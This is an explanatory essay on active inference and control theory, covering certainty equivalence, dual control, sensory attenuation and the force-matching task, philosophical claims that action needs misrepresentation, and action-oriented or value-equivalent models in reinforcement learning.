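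The accumulation of errors also explains why the biased controller overshot after collisions, a problem engineers call *windup*. On a real seven-joint arm, the controller also overshot a long way after a person pushed, pulled or held the arm. It never caught up with a target that moved back and forth in a smooth wave, partly because its model did not include a target velocity.

Combining estimation and control also makes a robot harder to adjust. *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020) reports that performance improved when the controller learned the precision of its senses, but fell significantly when it also learned the precision of its prior. The paper also warns that a biased belief could cause problems for any other part of the robot that needs to know where the arm is. A separate estimator can serve several parts of a robot that have different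 goals.

### Acting on the full posterior

Certainty equivalence is a strong form of separation, because the controller receives only a single best estimate. In a weaker form, the controller receives the agent's whole posterior, including how uncertain the agent is. Control theorists call this posterior the *belief state*. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) describes the standard result that treating the posterior as the state turns any partially observed problem of this kind into a fully observed one.

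The agent then updates its posterior using Bayes' rule, which requires its previous posterior, its last action, the new observation and its model of the world. Next, it chooses an action based on the updated posterior and its goals, which play no part in the update. This *belief-state separation* does not require linear dynamics, Gaussian noise or a quadratic cost, so it holds even without the conditions that Baltieri and Buckley find implausible for living things.

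Perception in such an agent is encapsulated from desires but not from motor commands. If the agent doesn't know its last action, it can infer the action as another hidden variable. Its estimate may then depend on its preferences, as with the agent that forgot whether it had switched on the heater, but only because those preferences are evidence about what it did.

The main weakness of belief-state separation is that a full posterior is usually too large to compute. A real agent has to approximate it, and the best approximation can depend on the agent's goals. An engineer with limited computing power might therefore do better by designing the estimator with the goal in mind. This is a reason to expect goals to influence which details an agent represents, but it leaves open whether goals should bias those details.

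### Acting in order to learn

Even an agent with an unbiased posterior can have good reasons to let perception and action influence each other. The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller facing an uncertain system has to both steer the system towards the goal and probe it in order to steer better later. He called this *dual control*.

Wang and colleagues study a simple case. Suppose an agent has two tries at setting a dial whose best setting is an unknown number, θ. Each reading equals θ times the current setting, plus noise with a variance of 1. The agent's loss is the squared distance between its setting and θ. Its initial belief about θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.

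A certainty-equivalent agent sets the dial to 0, its best guess. But with the dial at 0 the reading is pure noise, so the agent learns nothing and makes the same choice again. Moving the dial away from 0 increases the expected loss on the first try and makes the reading informative:

| First setting | Expected loss on first try | Expected loss on second try | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
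| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.00 | 6.25 |
| 0.87 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 5.75 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 0.40 | 6.65 |

The expected loss on the second try is the variance that remains after the first reading. The best first setting is about 0.87, even though the agent correctly regards 0 as its best guess. Compared with a setting of 0, this raises the expected loss on the first try by 0.75 and lowers it on the second by 3. The agent's belief about θ is accurate at every stage, given its evidence, and only its choice of action reflects the value of learning.

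Taking uncertainty into account is not enough to produce this behaviour. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) discusses a cautious controller that acts less forcefully when it is unsure how the system will respond. This avoids wild actions based on bad estimates, but very weak actions reveal little, so a sufficiently uncertain controller may do almost nothing and stay uncertain. A dual controller also takes into account how its actions will change its uncertainty.

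A dual controller values information only for its use in choosing later actions. On the last try it sets the dial to its best guess, because it will have no chance to use anything it learns. An agent that minimises expected free energy would still count expected information gain as a reason to probe. With the original belief about θ, a setting of 0.87 has an expected information gain of 0.69 on any try, including the last.

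Probing is pointless when actions can't change how much the agent will know. Control theorists then say that the actions have no *dual effect*. In the standard LQG problem, for example, pushing the block moves it but doesn't make the sensors any better or worse. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021) prove in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* that the same holds for active inference in linear-Gaussian systems when the agent has preferences about its observations. The terms that drive exploration become constant. All plans then offer the same information, so the agent chooses between them only by how well their outcomes fit its preferences.

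Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, identifies this result with certainty equivalence, which control theorists had studied decades earlier, and describes the resulting agent as behaving indistinguishably from a Kalman filter that feeds a controller. This is a problem for Baltieri and Buckley's 2018 argument, because where the separation principle holds, the planning version of active inference has the same architecture as the standard controller. Their conclusion applies at most to the continuous version with a goal prior.

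Corva also shows that a small change, making sensor noise depend on the agent's position, is enough to bring back the dual effect. Suppose an agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and is equally uncertain about where it will end up either way. If its sensor has a noise variance of 1 everywhere, the expected information gain is 0.55 for both actions. If the noise variance is instead 1 plus the square of the position, the expected gain is still 0.55 for staying but only 0.17 for moving. The agent now has a reason to prefer places where its sensor is more accurate, as people do when they walk closer to a sign to read it.

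When actions affect observations like this, a controller that ignores the effect can do badly. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) examines systems whose inputs change what the sensors pick up. One input adds to the cost without moving the state, so the LQG controller never uses it, however much it might improve sensing. The LQG design was optimal in some of the paper's cases and suboptimal in others. In some, it was a local maximum of the cost, so any small change to the design would have been an improvement.

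But certainty equivalence can hold even when there is a dual effect. Wang and colleagues show that acting on the best guess is still optimal for a single decision if it minimises the immediate cost and the expected future cost is the same whatever the agent does now. In the dial problem, suppose the future cost were θ² whatever the agent did later. Moving the dial would still teach the agent about θ, but the knowledge would be useless, so the agent should not accept a higher immediate cost to gain it. This is another case in which the simple, separated design is still the best one even though one of the classical conditions fails.

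Dual control makes perception and action depend on each other, since a good agent chooses its actions partly for what they will reveal. Enactive theorists are right to emphasise this. But belief-state separation allows for it, because the posterior represents the agent's uncertainty and the controller uses the posterior to choose actions. Actions affect perception by changing which observations arrive, and the agent then interprets those observations without reference to its goals.

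### Agents that have to infer their own actions

Active inference agents without an efference copy still need some way to take their own movements into account. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares two solutions in discrete time. *Action-aware* agents have a record of their past actions. The *action-unaware* agents of the previous section lack this record, so they treat each plan as a hypothesis about their past as well as an option for the future. The paper describes action-aware agents as now more common in discrete simulations, so Baltieri and Buckley's fourth premise does not hold for much of current active inference.

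The first experiment used a small T-shaped maze with a goal in the left arm. The second used the same 3 × 3 grid as Torresan and colleagues' study of preferences. As in that study, ten agents of each kind saw their location but had to learn what their actions did.

| | Action-aware | Action-unaware |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze: all ten agents mostly succeed from | Episode 33 | Episode 36 |
| Grid: all ten agents first succeed in | Episode 37 | Episode 38 |
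| Grid: later performance | Some drops, mostly above 60% success | The same, with deeper drops |
| Sets of beliefs about past states (grid) | 1 | 256 |

The action-unaware agents learned almost as quickly as the action-aware ones but made somewhat more mistakes. Both kinds learned nearly identical models of their actions' effects. So an agent can do without an efference copy, at least in a simple environment, which weakens the claim that perception strictly requires one.

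The agents in these tasks could easily work out what they had done. Moves always had the same effect and the agents saw exactly where they were, so an agent that had learned how its actions worked could usually tell that it had moved right because it was now one square further right. With blurred vision or slippery ground, several actions could explain the same observations, and a record of the command would be much more useful.

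An action-unaware agent lacks that record, so it has to keep a separate account of its past for every plan it might have been following, while an action-aware agent keeps only one (last row of the table). With four possible actions and plans of ten steps, the action-unaware agent would need over a million accounts.

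## Whether starting a movement requires a false belief

In the continuous-time version of active inference, predicted sensations replace motor commands, and reflexes make the predictions come true. But until an arm moves, the prediction that it is moving conflicts with accurate evidence that it is still. Some philosophers conclude that voluntary movement depends on the brain misrepresenting its own body.

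### How a prediction moves a limb

To start a movement, the brain sends the spinal cord a *proprioceptive prediction* (a prediction of the signals from sensors in the muscles, tendons and joints), which is compared with the actual signals. Any mismatch activates motor neurons, and the muscle contracts until the mismatch is gone.

The mismatch also travels up to the brain, where it counts as evidence against the prediction. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) describe this as a conflict between action and perception in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*. If the brain accepts this evidence, it concludes that the arm is still and stops predicting movement, which leaves the reflex with nothing to correct. So the brain has to reduce the precision it gives to this evidence until the movement is under way, a process called sensory attenuation.

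Suppose a hand is at 0 cm and the brain predicts that it is at 10 cm. As in the temperature example, the brain's estimate is an average of the prediction and the sensory evidence, weighted by precision. If the senses have nine times the precision of the prediction, the brain estimates that the hand is at 1 cm, and a mismatch of 1 cm drives the reflex. If sensory precision falls to a ninth of the prediction's, the estimate rises to 9 cm and the reflex pulls nine times as hard.

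Active inference also offers an explanation of why people can imagine raising an arm without raising it, which is puzzling if, as William James thought, the idea of a movement's sensations can trigger the movement. According to the theory, the brain can separately adjust the precision of the errors that go up to the brain and of those that go down to the muscles. To move, it lowers the precision of the ascending errors and keeps the descending ones precise. To imagine a movement or watch someone else's, it lowers the precision of the descending errors too, so the reflex doesn't respond.

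Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that presses with its finger. Its sense of touch registers any force, while its proprioception registers only the force it produces itself. They gave the agent a brief prior belief that it was pressing, and varied how much this belief reduced sensory precision, an effect called sensory attenuation. With strong attenuation, the agent pressed as predicted. As attenuation weakened, the movement shrank and eventually disappeared. They describe one intermediate setting both as a failure to move and as the point where movement reached about half its maximum, so the results suggest that movement fades gradually rather than stopping at a sharp threshold.

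### Wiese's argument

Wiese (2016), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, turns this account into a philosophical argument. It has five premises:

1. In active inference, a movement can start only if the brain gives little weight to evidence that the body is still.
2. The brain does this by estimating the precision of that evidence as lower than it really is.
3. These estimates are representations, so inaccurate ones are misrepresentations.
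4. The misrepresentations are systematically beneficial, because they reliably make action possible.
5. Active inference gives the best explanation of how action starts.

The first four premises support the conclusion that, if active inference is right, systematic misrepresentation enables action. The fifth is Wiese's reason for thinking that this actually happens in the brain.

Wiese defends the fourth premise with a test from *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), in which Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett asked when a false belief could be adaptive in its own right. They looked for errors that are *design features*, meaning that the error itself is useful. A cheap watch that loses ten seconds a day doesn't qualify, because it is good enough despite its error. Neither does a car's convex mirror, which makes objects look too far away as a *by-product* of giving the driver a wider view. One of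 their candidates for a useful error is parents' inflated opinion of their own children, which might make them better parents.

An error counts as a design feature if correcting it would impair the function. The inaccuracy of a watch fails this test, since a more accurate watch would work at least as well. But Wiese argues that if the brain estimated sensory precision accurately before a movement, the evidence that the body is still would cancel the prediction that it is moving, and the person would be virtually unable to move. On this argument, the low estimate would be a design feature. Wiese claims only that the error is useful now, whereas McKay and Dennett were asking what had been adaptive in our evolutionary past.

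Wiese argues that the brain would make a worse error if it kept its sensory precision accurate and instead held the prediction of movement with more confidence. In another simulation that Wiese cites, Brown and colleagues reduced the attenuation and multiplied the precision of the agent's higher-level beliefs by about 55. The agent moved and perceived the forces accurately, but it also inferred that something was pushing back against its finger. The reflex works only while the sensed force is below the predicted force, and an agent that is very confident in both has to explain the difference.

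However, a stronger reflex would also start the movement, with no change to sensory precision, because a higher gain can make up for a smaller error, as in the temperature example. Brown and colleagues' simulations varied precision but not the strength of the reflex, so they support the fourth premise only for a reflex of fixed strength.

### Metzinger's self-deception

A stronger reflex would still leave the brain's estimate of the hand's position wrong by 1 cm. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggested to Wiese that, before the limb moves, this estimate is itself a beneficial misrepresentation. Wiese leaves the question open because the estimate may function more like a desire than a belief.

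Metzinger (2017), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, is less cautious. He writes that sensorimotor estimates are misrepresentations before movement begins, and calls action initiation a "functionally adequate form of self-deception". The estimates become accurate as the imagined movement gradually becomes a real one.

Metzinger also makes a much broader claim, that *all* representations of goals are misrepresentations, because nothing in the physical world is intrinsically valuable. This claim doesn't depend on how muscles work, so it would apply equally to a robot that always knew exactly where its arm was. One can reject it without disputing any of the neuroscience, by holding that a goal is only what an agent is trying to bring about, whether or not it has intrinsic value. Even for the narrower claim, "self-deception" is a strong term, because the supposed error occurs in a process that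 is usually unconscious, and the person need not believe anything false about where their arm is.

### Pressing too hard

Much of the evidence for Wiese's fifth premise comes from studies of how people perceive their own touch. In the *force-matching task*, a motor presses on a person's resting left index finger, and the person then tries to reproduce the force. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested 12 people with forces between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons. In one condition, participants pressed on the left finger with their right index finger, through a force sensor. In the other, they controlled the motor with a joystick.

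Participants were fairly accurate with the joystick but consistently pressed too hard with their finger. The line relating the force they produced to the original force started 0.53 N higher and was 49% steeper for the finger than for the joystick. If the joystick had been perfectly accurate, this would mean pressing with about 3.5 N to match a force of 2 N. Shergill and colleagues concluded that a force feels weaker when people produce it themselves.

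The effect is very reliable. Wolpe, Ingram and colleagues found it in 315 of 322 adults aged 18 to 88 (*Ageing increases reliance on sensorimotor prediction through structural and functional differences*, 2016). On average, participants exceeded the original force by 1.20 N when pressing directly and by only 0.05 N when using a slider. Older adults pressed harder than younger ones.

Brown and colleagues explain the effect by assuming that people report a cautious estimate of force, at the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. Suppose an agent presses with 3 N and correctly estimates 3 N, but attenuation makes it so uncertain that the interval runs from 2 to 4 N. It will then report 2 N. If a motor applies 3 N while the agent isn't moving, the interval might run from 2.8 to 3.2 N, so the agent will report 2.8 N. With this rule, the simulated results closely resembled the human ones.

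The theory could also explain why people with schizophrenia overpress less than other people. They may have weaker attenuation and compensate by being overconfident in their predictions of movement. The simulated agent with this combination matched forces more accurately but falsely detected an opposing force, which Brown and colleagues compare to the delusion that someone else is controlling one's actions.

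### Cancelling the predicted touch

The main rival explanation uses a *forward model*, which takes an efference copy of the motor command and predicts what the movement will feel like. The brain uses this prediction to weaken the sensations of touch it expects, so touches from outside stand out. This explanation doesn't require reduced precision or a false belief that movement has already begun.

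Brown and colleagues object that movement also dulls touches that an experimenter applies, which the forward model cannot predict. The dulling can begin up to 400 milliseconds before the movement. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*, argue that this objection conflates two separate effects, the weakening of self-produced touch and *gating*, in which a moving limb becomes less sensitive to any touch.

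They tested both on the same finger in 24 people. Participants felt a 2 N tap on the left index finger and judged whether it was stronger or weaker than a comparison tap. The motor delivered the 2 N tap either by itself or when the participant tapped a sensor with the right hand. The left arm was either still or moving. The table gives approximate changes from the condition in which the motor tapped by itself and the arm was still.

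| Source of the tap | Left arm | Change in felt strength | Change in smallest noticeable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right hand | Still | −0.25 N | No reliable change |
| Motor | Moving | −0.08 N | +0.06 N |
| Own right hand | Moving | −0.34 N | +0.07 N |

The result in the top row is a problem for Brown and colleagues' explanation. The self-produced tap felt weaker, but people were just as good at judging its strength, so there was no sign of reduced precision. Active inference also doesn't explain why preparing to move the right hand should affect touch on a left hand that isn't going to move. Kilteni and Ehrsson think the theory may still explain gating, where movement did make judgements less precise.

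According to *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation* (2025), the weakening fades as the felt touch gets further in time or place from the touch that the movement should cause. A specific prediction would explain this selectivity better than a general loss of trust in the senses during movement.

*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) fitted a forward-model account to four sets of force-matching data. In a sample of 121 people, self-produced forces felt 38% weaker on average. Forces also varied more from trial to trial when people pressed directly than when they used a slider, even at the same average force. A noisy prediction would add this kind of variability. Brown and colleagues' model doesn't clearly predict it, though a version with extra sensory noise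 could.

Valè and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on 16 people in which the apparatus halved, preserved or doubled the force passing from one finger to the other. To produce the same force on the left finger, participants had to press four times as hard when the force was halved as when it was doubled. If effort or sensation in the pressing finger caused the weakening, the weakening should have varied greatly between conditions. But the ratio of direct to indirect matching force was about 1.2 in all three, so the weakening seems to depend on the force people expect to feel. The experiment had no slider condition, so Valè and colleagues estimated one from the sample of 121.

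They call the assumption that uncertain forces feel weaker "seemingly *ad hoc*" and say that it conflicts with the wider literature on perception. They also point out that the simulation reversed the task. It generated the agent's own force first and then matched an external force to it, so it left out the need to remember the original force.

Other findings are harder to assign to one theory. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, found that sensation was weakened even when a person's fingers unexpectedly failed to touch. This rules out the idea that the brain weakens a sensation only after judging that it was self-produced, but it doesn't clearly favor either theory, because both involve prediction.

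Wiese's best evidence against the forward model comes from tickling. In an early experiment, people rated their own touch as more ticklish when a robot disturbed their movements, supposedly because the touch was less predictable. Van Doorn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 but kept participants unaware of the disturbances, and the difference disappeared. This suggests that attention matters as well as predictability. Wiese concedes that the attention explanation may need further validation.

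The newer experiments weaken Wiese's fifth premise. Force matching was a central piece of evidence for it, but the forward model now explains force matching better. A defender can still cite gating, but gating shows only that touch becomes less precise on a moving limb, not that movement would be impossible without this loss of precision.

### A belief, a forecast or an instruction

Whether the prediction of movement is false depends on whether it is about the present or the future. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, it is a belief about the force the agent is exerting now, so it is false until the agent starts to press. A forecast such as "My hand will be at 10 cm in half a second" is compatible with the hand being at 0 cm now, and is true if the movement succeeds. The brain could make this forecast without ignoring any evidence.

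The signal to the spinal cord could also be an instruction. Setting a thermostat to 21 degrees doesn't misrepresent a room that is at 15. Brown and colleagues themselves compare their account to the equilibrium-point theory of motor control, in which the brain sets a target position and reflexes pull the limb towards it. If the target doesn't affect the brain's estimate of where the limb is, there is no false belief to protect from being corrected by sensory evidence.

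Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, gives the example of someone standing under a shower that is too hot. The best explanation of what they feel is that the shower is too hot, and any test they could run would confirm it. A system that only tested hypotheses about the present would have no reason to get out. Bruineberg concludes that predicting a wanted state is a different kind of process from ordinary hypothesis testing. The bather can correctly believe that the shower is too hot and still act to change that.

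Active inference uses one estimate for both purposes, so its critics and some of its defenders see a false belief here. Asking people where their hand is, the test suggested earlier for preference bias, could show whether the brain does the same. Their reports just before a movement should shift towards the intended position if the prediction is a belief about the present, but not if it is a forecast or an instruction. Force matching can't settle this because it measures how strong a touch feels.

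### What the precision estimate represents

Wiese's own argument concerns precision, so it doesn't depend on the prediction being false. But giving a signal low weight doesn't always mean misjudging its reliability. For example, a driver can ignore the radio at a junction without thinking the newsreader is unreliable.

Wiese considers the objection that precision estimates are just switches that turn sensory signals on and off. He replies that the signals are only reduced, since people in the force-matching task can still feel their own touch. This is weak evidence that the estimates represent anything, because a dimmer switch is gradual too and represents nothing about the reliability of the light. A better reason is that lower precision in Brown and colleagues' model also makes the agent less confident about the force it is exerting, as a belief that its senses were unreliable would. But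 Kilteni and Ehrsson failed to find this effect in the resting hand.

They did find less precise judgements on a moving limb, but the brain's low estimate of the signal's reliability may be correct there. Movement produces many signals from the skin, muscles and joints, which can mask a touch, so a brain that gave touch less weight would be adjusting to real noise. Wiese's claim requires the estimate to be too low *before* the limb moves, and the experiments don't compare the estimate with the signal's actual reliability at that time.

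The philosopher Andy Clark raised the related objection that, because active inference identifies attention with optimising precision, precision estimates should be optimal in some sense. Wiese accepts this, but replies that an estimate can be optimal for action and still be inaccurate about how much noise there is. Such an estimate would fit the definition of preference bias, because the intention to move has lowered it without any change in the evidence. But if precision is only a weight, the intention has changed how the brain uses its evidence without producing a false belief.

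### Errors about the body and errors about the world

Even if movement begins with a false estimate of the body, people may still perceive their surroundings accurately. Someone reaching for a cup has to locate it correctly. Under this account, the brain must discount signals that the arm is still, but it need not perceive the cup as closer to the hand than it is.

In Brown and colleagues' simulations, attenuation helped keep the agent's beliefs about the outside world accurate. With normal attenuation, the true external force always lay within the agent's 90% confidence interval. The agent inferred a false external force only when they reduced the attenuation and made the agent more confident in its predictions. Attenuation also made the agent less certain about what it was feeling, so it would be more likely to miss a touch from outside, but that is a loss of detail rather than a case of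 seeing or feeling what one wants.

People perceive self-produced touch as weaker than it is, and this error can affect other people. Shergill and colleagues asked six pairs of participants to take turns pressing on each other's fingers, telling each person to use the same force they had just received. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn. But movement doesn't require this error. People using the joystick also had to move a finger, and they reproduced the force much more accurately.

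## Learning a model that serves action instead of accuracy

Even if movement doesn't require a false belief, an agent might act better with a partly wrong model of the world. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, built light-seeking agents that behaved adaptively with a simple model that bore little resemblance to their environment. They called this approach "action-oriented". An *action-oriented model* represents only what matters for the agent's behaviour. Tschantz and colleagues asked how an agent could learn such a model, and whether the agent would benefit from the model's inaccuracies.

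### A bacterium with four probabilities to learn

The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, a behaviour called *chemotaxis*. It does this by "running" forward while the concentration is rising and otherwise "tumbling", which turns it in a random new direction. In Tschantz and colleagues' simulation, a run moves the agent forward by one unit. The agent senses a positive gradient if it faces the source of the chemical and a negative one if it faces away.

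A complete model of this world would include the agent's position and orientation, the location of the source and a map of the concentrations. The agent's model leaves all of these out. It has one hidden state, the local gradient, which is either positive or negative. The agent already knows that it senses the gradient correctly, so it only has to learn how likely a positive gradient is after each action. The approximate answers follow from the geometry:

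| Current gradient | Chance of a positive gradient after running | Chance of a positive gradient after tumbling |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Nearly 100% | About 50% |
| Negative | Nearly 0% | About 50% |

An agent that knows this table and prefers positive gradients will run when the gradient is positive and tumble when it is negative, which is all that chemotaxis requires. The numbers don't have to be exact. If the agent believes that a positive gradient will stay positive 80% of the time when it runs and 60% when it tumbles, it will still run, even though both numbers are wrong.

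### Four ways to gather experience

The agents started with random beliefs about these probabilities and updated them as they moved around. Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning:

- *Goal-directed* agents favoured actions that they expected to lead to a positive gradient.
- *Information-seeking* agents favoured actions that they expected to teach them the most about what actions do.
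- *Combined* agents added these two considerations together, as in expected free energy.
- *Random* agents chose without regard to either.

After the learning period, each agent started 400 units from the source and moved for 1,000 steps without further learning. All agents now chose actions by expected free energy, so that any differences would come from their models. The results are averages over 300 models for each strategy and length of learning. In a separate test, agents learned for 4,000 steps, and Tschantz and colleagues counted how many then failed to get more than 50 units closer to the source.

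| Strategy during learning | Progress towards the source | Accuracy of the model | Parameters that could be pruned | Failures after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Little better than with an untrained model | Lowest | Second most | 36% |
| Information-seeking | Good, but slower to learn | Joint highest | Fewer | 0% |
| Random | Good, but slower to learn | Joint highest | Fewer | 0% |
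| Combined | Good, and soonest | Second lowest | Most | 0% |

Accuracy here means closeness to a model with the same structure but unlimited experience of every action in every state. The combined agents learned to reach the source soonest even though their models were significantly less accurate than those of the random and information-seeking agents. They spent much of their time running up the gradient, so they learned more than any other group about running in a positive gradient and much less about the other three cases. The random and information-seeking agents spread their experience more evenly. (They were equally accurate in this tiny world, but information-seeking produced considerably more accurate models in a larger one.)

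To find redundant parameters, Tschantz and colleagues removed them one at a time and checked whether the model evidence increased. In the goal-directed agents, the parameters that most often proved redundant described running in a negative gradient and tumbling in a positive one. They call these parameters irrelevant to chemotaxis, which is a little too strong, because an agent that chooses to run in a positive gradient has to compare running with tumbling and so needs at least a rough idea of what tumbling would do.

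### Bad bootstraps

The goal-directed agents' failures show how an agent can stay badly wrong about an action it rejects. Its poor early model leads it to collect data that keep the model poor, which Tschantz and colleagues call a *bad bootstrap*.

Suppose an agent in a positive gradient starts out believing that tumbling will lead to a positive gradient 60% of the time and running only 40%. It tumbles and gradually learns that the correct figure is 50%. This is still higher than 40%, so the agent never tries running or discovers that it works nearly every time. Tschantz and colleagues examined a randomly chosen failed model and found a belief of this kind, which made the agent tumble continually. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps did not change the results.

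The goal-directed agents nevertheless had the lowest error when predicting the effects of the actions they chose. Tschantz and colleagues call this measure *active accuracy*, and it compares an agent's predictions with the true probabilities. An agent that only tumbles can get a perfect score by learning that tumbling works half the time, so high active accuracy is not evidence that a model is useful.

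Curiosity can break the cycle. When a combined agent started with one of the failed models, it tumbled for about 900 steps. As it became more certain about tumbling, it had less to learn from tumbling again, and eventually it ran instead. It then found that running kept the gradient positive, so it kept running. How soon this happens depends on how much weight the agent gives to information. Tschantz and colleagues set this weight by hand, multiplying the preference term by 1/10 to keep it in a similar range to the information term.

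### Which departures from the truth helped

Tschantz and colleagues conclude that their agents' models worked "because of" their departures from veridical representation, not only in spite of them. The simulation contains omission, error and preference bias, and the claim is more convincing for some of these than for others.

The omissions made learning much easier, because the agent had to learn a few probabilities instead of a map. But Tschantz and colleagues made the same omissions in every agent's model, so the omissions can't explain why the combined agents did better than the others. They also don't make the model false, because a tumble does lead to a positive gradient about half the time, averaged over the positions that the model ignores.

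An agent can also learn what to leave out of its model. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trained a neural network on images of a moving triangle, partly by having it infer which action led from one image to the next. When the agent could control the triangle's position but not its orientation, the network kept the position and averaged over the orientation, so reconstructed images showed a blurred blob in the right place. When the agent could also turn the triangle, the network kept the orientation too.

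The combined agents' inaccurate probabilities were ordinary errors caused by a lack of data. The agents' preferences affected which probabilities they got wrong. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preferences, the agents practised running down the gradient instead and learned most about that. But two agents with the same starting beliefs and the same experiences would have learned the same probabilities whatever they preferred. An agent could also be too pessimistic, as the one in the bad bootstrap was about running.

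By McKay and Dennett's test, an error is useful if correcting it would impair the function. The combined agents' errors don't meet this test, because an agent with perfectly accurate probabilities would run and tumble at the right times. Every random and information-seeking agent also managed at least some chemotaxis after 4,000 steps. The combined agents benefited from concentrating their experience where it mattered most, and their errors elsewhere were a by-product.

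Tschantz and colleagues base the strongest version of their claim on the remaining bias, preference bias. The agent's model includes a prior belief that positive gradients are more likely, which they describe as false from an objective and passive point of view, although the agent can make it true by acting. Without a preference between gradients, the agent would have no reason to climb. But, as usual in discrete-time active inference, the preference affected only how the agent scored its actions, not its estimate of the current gradient. A reward equal to the log of the preference would have produced the same choices. So the agents succeeded "because of" a misrepresentation only if a preference counts as a false description of the world.

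A real preference bias in the learned probabilities can sometimes help, as in *Optimistic World Models* (2026). This method adds a reward term to the training of the transition model, which makes the model exaggerate how well actions will turn out. The agent then tries promising actions and finds out whether they work. A bacterium that underrated running might escape its bad bootstrap this way. However, the guarantee that such an agent will eventually find the best policy assumes that the bias fades to zero, so the agent should use optimism only temporarily, to collect data.

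### Being right only about value

Reinforcement learning has a more exact version of the idea that a model should suit its use. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that a planner uses to evaluate a policy:

T(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, v(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same T in every state for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and value functions gets the same results from either model.

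Suppose an animal leaves a clearing and finds berries 30% of the time, nuts 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. Berries and nuts are each worth 4, so the trip is worth 2.4. Several models might describe it:

| Model | Berries | Nuts | Nothing | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Berries and nuts merged into "food" | 60% (food) | – | 40% | 2.4 |
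| No nuts | 60% | 0% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Wishful | 45% | 45% | 10% | 3.6 |

The first three models are value equivalent. The second omits a distinction but is otherwise correct, while the third is false. If the animal's values shaped its training, the third model's error counts as a preference bias, because the same data with different values could have produced different probabilities. But this bias doesn't consistently make good outcomes seem more likely. Value equivalence allows errors that cancel out and excludes the wishful model, which overestimates the trip's value.

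Grimm and colleagues proved that the most accurate model within a limited class may not be value equivalent, even when the class contains a model that is. They also compared training for accuracy with training for value in two small grid-like environments and a pole-balancing task. Models trained for value generally led to better policies, and the advantage was especially clear when the models had little capacity. The argument depends on limited resources, because the true model is value equivalent for every set of policies and values, so an agent with enough resources to use it would lose nothing by being accurate.

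The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Its model is trained to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but not the next board position. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of training has problems when outcomes are random. The earlier gamble pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If training draws one outcome from the model and penalises its squared difference from one real outcome, the correct model's outcome differs from the real one 18% of the time, for an average penalty of 4.5. A model in which the gamble never wins is wrong only 10% of the time, for an average penalty of 2.5. Training therefore favours the false model, which undervalues the gamble.

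Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions. The penalties become 2.25 for the correct model and 2.5 for the false one. The correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid robots but helped less on simulated dogs. To perform above a trivial level on the humanoid tasks, the agents had to be trained to predict the model's next internal state as well as value.

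### When accuracy and control come apart

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the underlying problem. Researchers usually train a model to predict well and then use it to earn reward, but better prediction doesn't always lead to more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model with limited capacity that learns to predict images. It may use most of that capacity on the background, which fills most of the picture, and poorly represent a small moving object that matters for control. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, add that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or behave in ways that never expose the errors of a poor one.

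The mismatch between a model's accuracy and its usefulness for action can be large. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Lambert and colleagues found correlations as low as 0.07 between a model's predictive likelihood and the reward it led to on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They could also halve an agent's return by altering its model without changing the model's likelihood.

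Recent results are mixed on whether better predictions lead to higher return. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that, in a simulated lunar landing task, an agent's return could rise and then collapse while its model's predictions kept improving. *ε-WM* (2026) compared eleven models, all using the same planner, on a task in which a simulated robot's joints fail. The most accurate model also earned the highest return.

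These findings are compatible if the effect of an error depends on where in the model it occurs. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested an agent that had to work out which of two goals was active. When noise was added to the variable that carried this information, the agent failed in 43 of 240 episodes, and in 35 of these it walked into a hazard. The model's total prediction error did not indicate which episodes would fail.

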